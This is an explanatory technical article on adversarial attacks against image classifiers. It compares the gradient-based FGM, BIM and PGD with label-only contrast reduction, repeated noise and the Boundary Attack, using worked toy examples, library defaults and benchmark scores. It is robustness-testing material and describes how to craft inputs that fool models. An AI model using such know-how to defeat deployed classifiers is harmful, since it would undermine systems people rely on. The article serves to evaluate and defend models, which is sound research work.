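# Gradient-based and decision-based adversarial attacks: FGM, BIM and PGD compared with contrast reduction and repeated noise

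## What are the two kinds of attack, and what must each know about the model?

An adversarial attack slightly changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a network that labels a picture "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. Researchers attack their own models mainly to measure how robust the models are, and the result depends a good deal on which attack they use.

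Foolbox, an open-source Python library for testing models against adversarial attacks, includes two groups of attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) use the derivative of the model's error to compute how to change the image. Contrast reduction and repeated noise don't use a derivative, so an attacker can run them knowing far less about the model. Contrast reduction fades the image towards grey. Repeated noise adds random Gaussian or uniform values many times and keeps a version that fools the model.

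### A four-pixel example

A classifier takes an image as a list of d pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, d is 784. For CIFAR-10, which has colour images in ten classes, d is 3,072 because each image has 32 by 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values. An example with four pixels is enough to show how this works.

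Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take the image x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9), whose true class is A. Suppose the model computes a score

z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.2

and returns A if z is positive and B otherwise. Here z is 0.3, so the model is right. The logistic formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the score into a probability of 0.57 for class A.

The loss increases as the model gives the true class less probability. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.55 here. During training, a developer differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, here (−0.85, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85). Brightening the fourth pixel raises the loss at the same rate as brightening the first pixel lowers it.

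Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the changed image and the original, and y for the true label. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, the technical report that introduced the library, give the approximation on which gradient-based attacks rest:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇L(x, y)

Moving every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the loss gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The formula predicts a loss of 0.81, and the true value is 0.85. The score drops to −0.3, and the model returns B. Only three of the sixteen ways of moving all four pixels up or down by 0.1 change the label, so the direction matters a lot here.

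A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, 0.1 in this case. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.2. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, would give the same l2 norm but double the l∞ norm. The budget ε is the largest perturbation that an attack may use, in a stated norm. An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies after someone has changed it within the budget. Budgets usually assume pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A common l∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists this budget as the intended threat for two of the defended models it tests.

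### Fixed budgets, smallest perturbations and two ways of scoring

An attacker can fix the budget in advance and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Dong and colleagues call the result a constrained perturbation. Alternatively, the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, which they call an optimized one. On the four-pixel image, an attack with a fixed l∞ budget of 0.1 succeeds, which shows only that this budget is sufficient. A search for the smallest perturbation also gives the distance needed to change the label, which is just over 0.05 in the l∞ norm or just over 0.095 in the l2 norm.

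Those two distances are the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights and the score divided by the weights' Euclidean length. These formulas work because the toy model is linear, and deep networks have no equivalent. Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation over many inputs, but concede that finding that minimum is close to impossible in practice. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance. A failed attack gives no bound and doesn't show that the model is robust, since a better attack may exist. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommend running as many attacks as possible on each input and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

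Either kind of result can be converted into the other. Given the smallest perturbation for every image, one can count how many fall below each ε and plot success against budget. For an attack with a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues run a binary search over ε to find where it starts to work. Readers should check which version of an attack a paper used, because the same name can refer to both. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, the l∞ form of FGM) in the 2017 release of Foolbox searched for the smallest step that worked, while the current library also lets the user fix the size.

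Papers also score attacks in two ways. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images, including those the model got wrong from the start, that it still classifies correctly under attack. As long as the attack does not accidentally correct an existing mistake,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

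The gap between the two can be wide. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues test, an undefended network has a clean accuracy of 92.6%, and a network with certified training, which comes with a provable guarantee, has 66.3%. If an attack succeeded on a quarter of the images each network classifies correctly, their robust accuracies would be 69.5% and 49.7%, even though the attack worked equally well on both. These definitions are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack must make the model return one particular wrong label, which is harder.

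### Levels of access

FGM, BIM and PGD need the true label and the gradient of the loss at each step. Getting the gradient normally requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. FGM takes one step along the gradient, while BIM and PGD take several. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) defines BIM as starting from the original image and PGD as starting from a random point near it.

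Some models return probabilities or logits (the raw class scores from which the probabilities are computed), but their weights are private. A score-based attack uses these outputs, often to estimate the gradient. In the four-pixel example, brightening the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0085, which gives a slope of −0.85, and three more queries recover the rest of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image would take 3,072 such queries for a single gradient. For this reason, Rauber and colleagues warn that the numerical differentiation attack in their library suits only small inputs. Later methods such as NES, which Dong and colleagues include in their benchmark, estimate the whole gradient from random samples instead.

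An attacker with label access can submit images and see only the final class the model assigns. Many deployed systems work this way, so Brendel and colleagues gave attacks that use only this information their own name, decision-based attacks. They also argued for naming attacks by the information they use, since a term like "oracle attack" doesn't specify what the oracle returns.

An attacker with no access at all to the target model usually trains or obtains a surrogate, attacks it with gradients, and hopes that the same image fools the target. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, still sorts attacks by whether they use gradients, scores, hard labels or substitute models.

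One query gives an attacker much more information at some levels of access than at others. For a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient contains 3,072 numbers, a set of scores contains ten, and a label identifies one of ten classes.

### What each attack consumes

The table shows what each attack requires to build one adversarial image at Foolbox's documented default settings. It includes two more label-only attacks for comparison.

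| Attack | Gradients | Label queries | What the model's output decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 1 | 0 | direction of the one step |
| BIM | 10 | 0 | direction of every step |
| PGD, l∞ | 40 | 0 | direction of every step |
| PGD, l2 | 50 | 0 | direction of every step |
| Repeated noise, Gaussian or uniform | 0 | up to 100, plus 1 on the clean image | which draw to keep |
| Contrast reduction, fixed budget | 0 | 0 | nothing |
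| Contrast reduction, binary search | 0 | about 15 | how far to fade the image |
| Boundary Attack | 0 | at least 1 per step, up to 25,000 steps | where to search next |

Repeated noise uses its extra query to check whether the model already misclassifies the clean image, in which case no attack is needed. After a gradient attack or fixed-budget contrast reduction, the tester needs one more query to learn whether the finished image fools the model, but the attack itself does not use the result.

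PGD and repeated noise differ only modestly in computing time at their default settings. A gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, while a label takes only a forward pass, so PGD's forty gradients and repeated noise's hundred labels require computation of the same order. Any advantage PGD shows at these settings therefore doesn't come from vastly more computation.

### Three uses of a label under one name

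In their 2017 report, Rauber and colleagues sort the library's attacks into gradient-based, score-based and decision-based. They class uniform noise, Gaussian noise and contrast reduction as decision-based, along with the far more elaborate Boundary Attack. They describe decision-based attacks as relying on the model's class decision and requiring neither gradients nor probabilities.

That description was accurate for all of them in 2017. The library's noise and contrast attacks each ran a line search, raising the strength and checking the label until it changed. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, a documentation page for the older version 2.3, groups the attacks the same way, and its contrast reduction tries 1,000 levels by default. The current library still offers such searches, but it has added a contrast reduction of fixed size that can run without any labels.

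Later papers adopted this classification. *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to identify an attack from the image it produces, puts Gaussian noise, contrast reduction and the Boundary Attack in one decision-based family. Its summary table marks the noise attacks as gradient-based, but this looks like a mistake because it contradicts the text and the same rows are labelled "black-box". *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (Moitra, Kim and Panda, 2022) also lists Gaussian noise as decision-based.

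Papers disagree about whether repeated noise and contrast reduction are decision-based attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) calls random Gaussian noise "a basic white box attack", which is hard to defend, because adding noise to an image requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Dong and colleagues call the Boundary Attack the first decision-based method, and so exclude noise and contrast reduction from the category. Brendel and colleagues write that a search along a random direction can qualify as decision-based, but that it needs perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of typical gradient-based attacks.

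This classification is defensible by its own criterion, which limits what an attack may use. But it groups attacks that use the label in quite different ways, so a reader learns little from a claim that a model "withstands decision-based attacks" without knowing which ones the tester ran.

Contrast reduction at a fixed budget uses no information about the model. The perturbation depends only on the image, the chosen grey value and the budget, so it is the same for every model. Applied to the four-pixel image with an l2 budget of 0.2, it gives roughly (0.69, 0.37, 0.56, 0.75), which the model still labels A. A larger budget would not help, because the model also labels a uniform mid-grey image A. The attack needs less information than even a surrogate attack, which requires training data or a second model. The binary-search version uses the model's labels, but only to decide how far to move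 the image toward grey.

In a repeated noise attack, the attacker draws a random perturbation of the permitted size, submits the perturbed image to the model, and keeps the perturbation if the label changes. Every draw comes from the same distribution, so the attack doesn't use anything that earlier failures revealed about the model. This hardly matters on the four-pixel image, where randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 has a three in sixteen chance of success on every attempt.

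Boundary-following attacks use the model's labels to guide their search. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already misclassifies, tries small random moves that bring it closer to the original, and accepts those that leave the label wrong. Each new move starts from the last accepted image. Brendel and colleagues report perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks they compared, although the Boundary Attack, like repeated noise, sees only the model's labels. It queries the model far more often, with a default limit of 25,000 steps in Foolbox compared with a hundred draws for repeated noise.

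## How do FGM, BIM and PGD turn a gradient into a perturbation?

An attacker who has the input gradient must still decide how far to move each pixel, and the best choice depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation budget. FGM computes these changes once, while BIM and PGD recompute them at every step from a new gradient.

### The best single step in each norm

In the linear approximation from the previous section, a perturbation δ raises the loss by δ · g, the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all pixels, where g is the gradient at the original image. The attacker therefore needs the perturbation that maximizes this sum while staying within the budget.

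With an l∞ budget, every pixel may move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. Pixel i adds the most, ε|gᵢ|, when it moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss. Treating every pixel this way gives

δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain in loss of ε‖g‖₁

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

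With an l2 budget, the pixels share one total length, so it pays to spend more of it on the steep ones. The dot product δ · g equals ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when δ has the full length ε and points the same way as g:

δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, with a gain in loss of ε‖g‖₂

On the four-pixel image from the previous section, g is (−0.85, 0.43, −0.43, 0.85), so ‖g‖₁ is 2.55 and ‖g‖₂ is 1.35. With an l∞ budget of 0.1, the sign formula gives the same perturbation as in that section, which lowered the score to −0.3. Its predicted gain is 0.26. An l2 attack with a budget of 0.2 gives a perturbation of the same Euclidean length, but distributes it across the pixels as (−0.126, +0.063, −0.063, +0.126). This has a slightly higher predicted gain of 0.27 and would lower the score to −0.33.

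But the fourth pixel started at 0.9, and this step would take it to 1.026, which is brighter than white, so the attack has to clip it to 1. The score then ends at −0.28, and the perturbation's length falls to 0.18, which leaves some of the budget unused. FGM stops there, but an attack that takes further small steps can use the rest on the other three pixels and bring the score to about −0.32.

Neither formula depends on the overall size of the gradient, which is useful because that size varies with the model's confidence. In the toy model, each slope is the corresponding weight with its sign reversed, multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class. If the model gave class A a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.57, every slope would be about 400 times smaller, and an attack that added a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would barely change the image. The *Technical Report on the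 CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the FGSM formula with the raw gradient instead of its sign. Read literally, that formula's ε would not be a budget in any norm.

For a linear model, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the l∞ budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks also behave linearly enough for the same step to work.

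### Why one long step goes wrong

Adding the term 40(x₁ − 0.8)² to the toy model's score makes the loss surface curve. At the original image, the term and its slope are both zero, so the score is still 0.3, the gradient is unchanged, and FGM computes the same perturbation. But that perturbation darkens the first pixel by 0.1, so the new term adds 0.4 to the score. The score ends at 0.1 instead of −0.3, and the model still returns A.

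Changing the budget doesn't make the sign step succeed. Before clipping, a step of size ε gives a score of 0.3 − 6ε + 40ε², which never drops below 0.075, and clipping only weakens the attack further. Yet an adversarial example exists within a budget of 0.1. Darkening the first pixel by 0.025 and moving the other three by 0.1 gives a score of −0.125.

BIM finds an adversarial example here. With ε = 0.1, Foolbox's default step is 0.02. After two steps, the first pixel is 0.04 darker and its slope has changed sign, so the third step brightens it by 0.02. The other three pixels keep moving in their original directions. The label changes after the fourth step, when the score reaches −0.036.

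Experiments on trained networks also show that the gradient at the original image becomes a worse guide as the budget grows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that larger adversarial perturbations correlated less with the original gradient, and some had a negative dot product with it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels. Accuracy under the one-step attack hardly changed between budgets of 2 and 32, and BIM produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48.

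*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks that divide the space of images into regions and are linear within each one. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the networks were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. That seems too strong a verdict on the attack itself, since a slope can change at many boundaries without changing sign. Mądry and colleagues observed that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

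### BIM and PGD, step by step

Apart from the starting point, BIM and PGD share one procedure:

1. Choose a starting perturbation. BIM starts with δ = 0, and PGD draws a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α, adding α · sign(g) for l∞ or α · g/‖g‖₂ for l2.
4. Project δ back onto the budget if the step has taken it outside.
5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel has a valid value.
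6. Return to step 2 until the attack has taken the chosen number of steps.

Projection moves the perturbation to the nearest point inside the budget. For l∞, the attack clips each pixel's change separately to between −ε and ε. For l2, if the perturbation is longer than ε, the attack multiplies all of it by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, the two-pixel perturbation (0.12, 0.05) has an l2 length of 0.13. With a budget of 0.1, the l∞ projection reduces only the first change, giving (0.1, 0.05), while the l2 projection shrinks both, giving (0.092, 0.038).

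Kurakin and colleagues defined BIM only for l∞ and combined the projection and the clipping in one formula, which keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Clipping after an l2 projection also keeps the perturbation within the budget, because it only moves pixels back towards their original values.

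The random start lets PGD explore parts of the budget that a path from the original image might never reach. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different perturbations, roughly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar, so one run usually does about as well as another. Extra starts still make the attack succeed on a few more images. On the team's defended MNIST network, using twenty starts instead of one lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%.

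### How far the default steps can travel

The greatest distance an attack can travel is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The table compares the default settings in Foolbox with those in the original papers.

| Setting | Steps | Step size | Greatest total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, BIM (l∞ and l2) | 10 | 0.2ε | 2ε |
| Foolbox, l∞ PGD | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε |
| Foolbox, l2 PGD | 50 | 0.025ε | 1.25ε |
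| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM at ε = 8/255 | 10 | ε/8 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD on MNIST | 40 | ε/30 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD for training on CIFAR-10 | 7 | ε/4 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10 | 20 | ε/4 | 5ε |

BIM starts at the original image, so with Foolbox's defaults it can reach the edge of the budget in five steps and has another five to change direction. PGD starts at a random point, where a pixel's change can be anywhere between −ε and +ε. Its forty default steps of ε/30 can move a pixel by at most 1.33ε, so a pixel that starts at −ε can't reach the opposite edge, which is 2ε away.

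This shortfall would matter most on a linear model, where the gradient never changes sign. If PGD draws its starting point uniformly, a third of the pixels would stop short of the edge of their allowed range, and the attack would achieve on average eight-ninths of the gain that FGSM gets from a single step. The l2 version has a similar problem. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random starting perturbation almost always has a length close to ε and lies nearly at right angles to the gradient. Fifty steps of 0.025ε turn it to within about 32 degrees of the gradient, which gives about 85% of the one-step gain.

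On a linear model, the one-step attack beats PGD at Foolbox's default settings. Deep networks are usually nonlinear enough that PGD gains more from the extra gradients than it loses in distance. But for a nearly linear model or a very small perturbation budget, it is better to run more steps or turn off the random start.

Foolbox's default step size for l∞ PGD is a fixed fraction of the budget, taken from the MNIST setting of Mądry and colleagues (steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3). On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this gives steps of about a quarter of a brightness level, compared with two levels in the paper. Foolbox's default PGD on CIFAR-10 is therefore a noticeably different attack from the paper's.

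### Where the three attacks came from

Before FGSM, researchers searched for adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that took too much computation to run repeatedly during training. Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to generate examples quickly enough to train on. Because the attack succeeded with a step derived from a linear approximation, they also used it as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Many researchers had suspected that extreme non-linearity was the cause.

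Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after someone had printed and photographed them. They presented BIM as a simple extension of the one-step attack, with steps of a single brightness level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is just enough to reach the limit ε while keeping the computation manageable. They also introduced a targeted version that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, because ImageNet has many similar classes and an untargeted attack might only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

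Mądry and colleagues were mainly interested in defence. They described robust training as a problem in which an attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the developer looks for the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. They used PGD for the attacker's part. They found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

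They also warned against testing a defence with FGSM alone. One earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the reported accuracy mostly reflected a weak attack.

### Overlapping names

In Foolbox, the short name FGM refers to the l2 form of the one-step attack, but PGD refers to the l∞ form of the iterative attack. A user who runs "FGM" and "PGD" with the same ε is therefore comparing attacks in different norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, PGD's perturbation can then be up to 55 times as large in l2 norm as FGM's.

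The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the l2 form of the one-step attack as "Fast Gradient L2" and a variant that divides the gradient by its largest entry as "Fast Gradient L∞". This variant moves pixels with smaller slopes less than the full distance, so it isn't the best l∞ step despite its name. On the original four-pixel model, it lowers the score to −0.2, while FGSM lowers it to −0.3.

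The boundary between BIM and PGD is less clear. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that BIM is also called Iterative FGSM or I-FGSM. Mądry and colleagues call multi-step FGSM "essentially" projected gradient descent, and their formula for it has no random start, which they add only when they describe their experiments. Software tends to treat BIM and PGD as settings of one attack. A single class in CleverHans runs either one, depending on whether the user turns on the random start, and Foolbox's older documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, describes BIM as PGD without a random start.

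*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for another library, likewise implements BIM as l∞ PGD without a random start. It also states that the original BIM targets the least likely class, confusing the two methods in Kurakin and colleagues' paper.

At their default settings, Foolbox's BIM and PGD differ in the number of steps and the step size as well as the random start, so a gap between their results doesn't show which of the three caused it.

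### How the three rank against newer gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) provides a good test of this conjecture. The team ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks from several libraries on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Because BIM and PGD work with a fixed perturbation budget, they ran each attack ten times per image with different budgets to find the smallest that worked. That left about 99 steps per run, far more than Foolbox's defaults.

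The benchmark plots robust accuracy against budget for each attack and compares the curve with that of an ideal attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = (ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the two curves up to ε₀. An attack that matches the best known perturbation on every image scores 100%. The table gives averages over five CIFAR-10 models, using Foolbox's versions of FGM, BIM and PGD. Auto-PGD is a variant of PGD that reduces its step size during the run instead of keeping it fixed.

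| Attack | Optimality in l∞ | Optimality in l2 |
|---|---|---|
| FGM (FGSM in l∞) | 62.9% | 38.2% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 79.7% |
| BIM | 94.6% | 88.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement in l∞ comes from taking more than one step. More than half of the remaining gap between PGD and Auto-PGD comes from a single model, whose defence makes its gradients unreliable. On that model, PGD scores 76% and Auto-PGD scores 93.2%. On the other four models, the gap is between 2.5 and 4.4 points. The conjecture therefore holds fairly well in l∞, the norm that Mądry and colleagues studied, and less well in l2.

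BIM scores higher than PGD on all five models in both norms, although many papers treat PGD as the stronger attack. The scoring may explain part of this, because the benchmark keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any step of a run. BIM starts at the original image and passes through small perturbations before reaching the edge of the budget, whereas PGD starts with a perturbation that already uses most of the budget. On ImageNet in l∞, BIM also scores slightly higher than the standard Auto-PGD, 98% to 97%, while a version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes scores highest at 99.2%.

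The curved toy model suggests why a shrinking step helps. With a fixed step of 0.02, BIM's change to the first pixel keeps alternating between 0.02 and 0.04 and never settles on the best value, 0.025. Cinà and colleagues report that no attack that ranked first in any norm uses a fixed step size. Nearly all the leading attacks also normalise the gradient, as FGM, BIM and PGD do.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD. Average l∞ scores for plain PGD range from 88.2% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to 93.2% in AdvLib, another attack library, but the toolbox's version of Auto-PGD scores only 77.5%. A similar drop occurs in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. The team traced that drop to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the query limit too early. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD code scores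 39.1% in l∞ and AdvLib's version scores 97%. The two versions maximise different loss functions by default.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still list Auto-PGD among the few attacks that consistently lead in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the same benchmark. They advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the leading attacks missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

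## What does a contrast reduction attack do to an image?

Contrast reduction moves every image straight towards a uniform grey, whichever model is being attacked. Dark pixels get lighter and light pixels get darker, so the picture fades, but every edge stays where it was.

### The formula

The attack blends the original image x with a grey image t, in which every pixel has the same value:

x′ = x + η(t − x)

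The number η is the share of the contrast that the attack removes, so the difference between any two pixels shrinks to 1 − η times its original size. At η = 0 the image is unchanged, and at η = 1 every pixel is the same grey. Foolbox lets the user choose this grey on a scale from the lowest allowed pixel value (0) to the highest (1), with mid-grey (0.5) as the default.

Ordinary image-editing software uses the same formula. NVIDIA documents a contrast function that multiplies each pixel's distance from a chosen centre by a factor equivalent to 1 − η. A factor of 0 produces uniform grey.

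The perturbation is η(t − x), so its l2 norm is η times the distance from the image to grey. Foolbox's fixed-budget version applies a perturbation of a given l2 size, which determines η:

η = min(1, ε/‖t − x‖₂)

Capping η at 1 stops the attack at grey. Without the cap, a large budget would push the pixels past grey, and at η = 2 the formula would give 1 − x, the photographic negative. Foolbox offers inversion as a separate attack.

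The four-pixel image (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9) is 0.55 from mid-grey in l2 distance, so an l2 budget of 0.2 gives η = 0.37. This lowers the model's score only from 0.3 to 0.26, and full grey would lower it only to 0.2. Another grey value wouldn't help, because this model's weights sum to zero and it therefore gives every uniform image the same score.

Changing the constant in the score from 0.2 to −0.05 makes the attack succeed. The original image then scores 0.05 and the grey image −0.05, so the label changes just past η = 0.5, at an l2 distance of 0.27 from the original. The smallest perturbation that changes the label has an l2 norm of only 0.016. Contrast reduction needs a perturbation 17 times as large in this example because the line from the original image to the grey one is almost at right angles to the gradient.

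### How far an MNIST digit is from grey

Most pixels in an MNIST image are close to 0 or 1, so each is about 0.5 from mid-grey. With 784 pixels, the l2 distance from the image to uniform grey is about 0.5 × √784 = 14. An l2 budget of 2 therefore removes about a seventh of the contrast, and the digit is still easy to read. The table shows what happens to a purely black and white digit as η increases.

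| η | Black becomes | White becomes | l2 norm | l∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| 1/7 | 0.071 | 0.929 | 2 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 0.5 |

A 784-pixel image is at most 14 from mid-grey in l2 distance, and a low-contrast image is much closer. If every pixel were only 0.1 from grey, the distance would be 2.8, and the same budget of 2 would remove 71% of the contrast. A fixed l2 budget therefore removes a much larger share of the contrast from low-contrast images than from high-contrast ones.

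### Searching for the smallest η

Foolbox's search versions of the attack look for the smallest η that changes the label. The linear search tests evenly spaced points on the line from the image to grey, while the binary search repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change of label. Fifteen halvings narrow η to within 0.0001, while a linear search of 1,000 steps narrows it only to within 0.001.

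But a binary search can miss the nearest error if the label changes more than once along the line. Suppose a model misclassifies a digit for η between 0.3 and 0.4, classifies it correctly from there to 0.8, and misclassifies it beyond 0.8. A binary search that tests 0.5 finds a correct label, continues towards grey and converges to 0.8. A linear search finds the error at 0.3. On MNIST, the l2 distance would be about 11.2 for the binary search and 4.2 for the linear search.

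The *contrast reduction* module (2019) in Baidu's Perceptron library for testing models contains a linear search of this kind. It starts with the smallest change, increases η in steps of 0.001, and by default stops at the first misclassification. An image whose label changes at η = 0.1 takes about 100 queries, while one whose label never changes takes all 1,000.

A user can choose the norm in which Foolbox's search versions measure distance. The choice changes the reported distance but not the image that a search should look for. Every norm of the perturbation grows in proportion to η, so the smallest successful η gives the smallest successful perturbation on this line in l2, l∞ or any other norm.

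The symbol ε can be confusing because some sources use it for η, which is one minus the contrast level. Foolbox's documentation for version 2.3 does this, as do Baidu's code and *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a study of defences that add noise to a network. In these sources, an ε of 0.1 removes a tenth of the contrast. On MNIST that is an l2 perturbation of about 1.4, far more than an l2 budget of 0.1 would allow.

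### When every image becomes the same grey

At η = 1, all images become the same grey image, so a deterministic model gives them all the same label. Suppose a digit classifier labels this image 8. The attack then succeeds on every correctly classified image except the 8s. If the ten digits are equally common and the model is equally accurate on each, the success rate is 90%.

This success rate would be 90% for both a fragile model and a robust one, so it doesn't measure robustness. A uniform grey image also contains no digit for a person to recognise. The search versions have the same problem because they can continue to uniform grey, where every image outside the grey image's class is misclassified. They may even find an error for an 8, if the label changes and then changes back along the way. A search's success rate is therefore informative only when reported with the distances at which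 the labels changed.

Testers can use the full-grey limit to check their code. On MNIST, a fixed-budget attack with an l2 budget of 14 or more must succeed on every correctly classified image except those in the class the model assigns to the grey image. Any other result indicates a mistake in the test, such as wrong pixel bounds.

### Why repeating the attack adds nothing

Contrast reduction has no random element, so running it again produces the same picture, and a deterministic model returns the same label. Repeating the attack therefore does not raise its success rate.

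Applying the attack to its own output changes the image further but exceeds the budget. After a first step with an l2 budget of 2, an MNIST digit's l2 distance from grey falls from 14 to 12. A second step of the same size moves the image in the same direction, so the total perturbation is 4 and the result is the same as a single attack with a budget of 4.

Changing the target grey, for example from black to white, creates a new attack that perturbs the image in a different direction. Repeating the same attack can also help if the model adds random noise to its own computations, because it may return different labels for the same image. The defences in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* add this kind of noise.

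### Preprocessing that undoes the attack

Some networks standardise each image before classifying it. They subtract the mean m of the image's own pixels and divide by their standard deviation s. Contrast reduction changes both:

m′ = (1 − η)m + ηt and s′ = (1 − η)s

Subtracting the new mean from the faded image removes the added grey, which leaves (1 − η)(x − m). Dividing by the new standard deviation cancels the factor 1 − η:

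(x′ − m′)/s′ = (x − m)/s

The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for every η below 1. For the four-pixel image, both the original and the faded version become (0.65, −1.53, −0.22, 1.09). At η = 1 the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

Developers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is slightly inexact. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a constant of 0.001, an image that has lost 90% of its contrast comes out of standardisation with about 97% of its usual contrast. Rounding matters more if the attacker has to save the image with 256 brightness levels. At η = 0.99, the full range from black to white spans fewer than three levels, so rounding removes most of the detail and standardisation cannot restore it.

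Normalisation with a mean and standard deviation computed once for the whole dataset doesn't undo the attack. Suppose the mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.31. Black and white pixels then enter the network as −0.42 and 2.81. After the attack removes a seventh of the contrast, they enter as −0.19 and 2.58, so the gap between them is still a seventh smaller.

Two networks with the same architecture and weights can therefore give very different results under contrast reduction if only one of them standardises each image. If the attack fails at every η below 1, the tester should check for per-image standardisation before calling the network robust. Standardisation gives no comparable protection against FGM, BIM or PGD, because an attacker can include it when computing the gradient.

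*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* considers two other defences. The first reduces the colour depth by rounding each colour value to one of a few levels, which returns slightly faded pixels to their original level. This helped somewhat in tests with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and coarser rounding helped more. With 32 levels, black and white pixels return to their original values only while η is below about 0.03, so this defence soon stops working as η increases.

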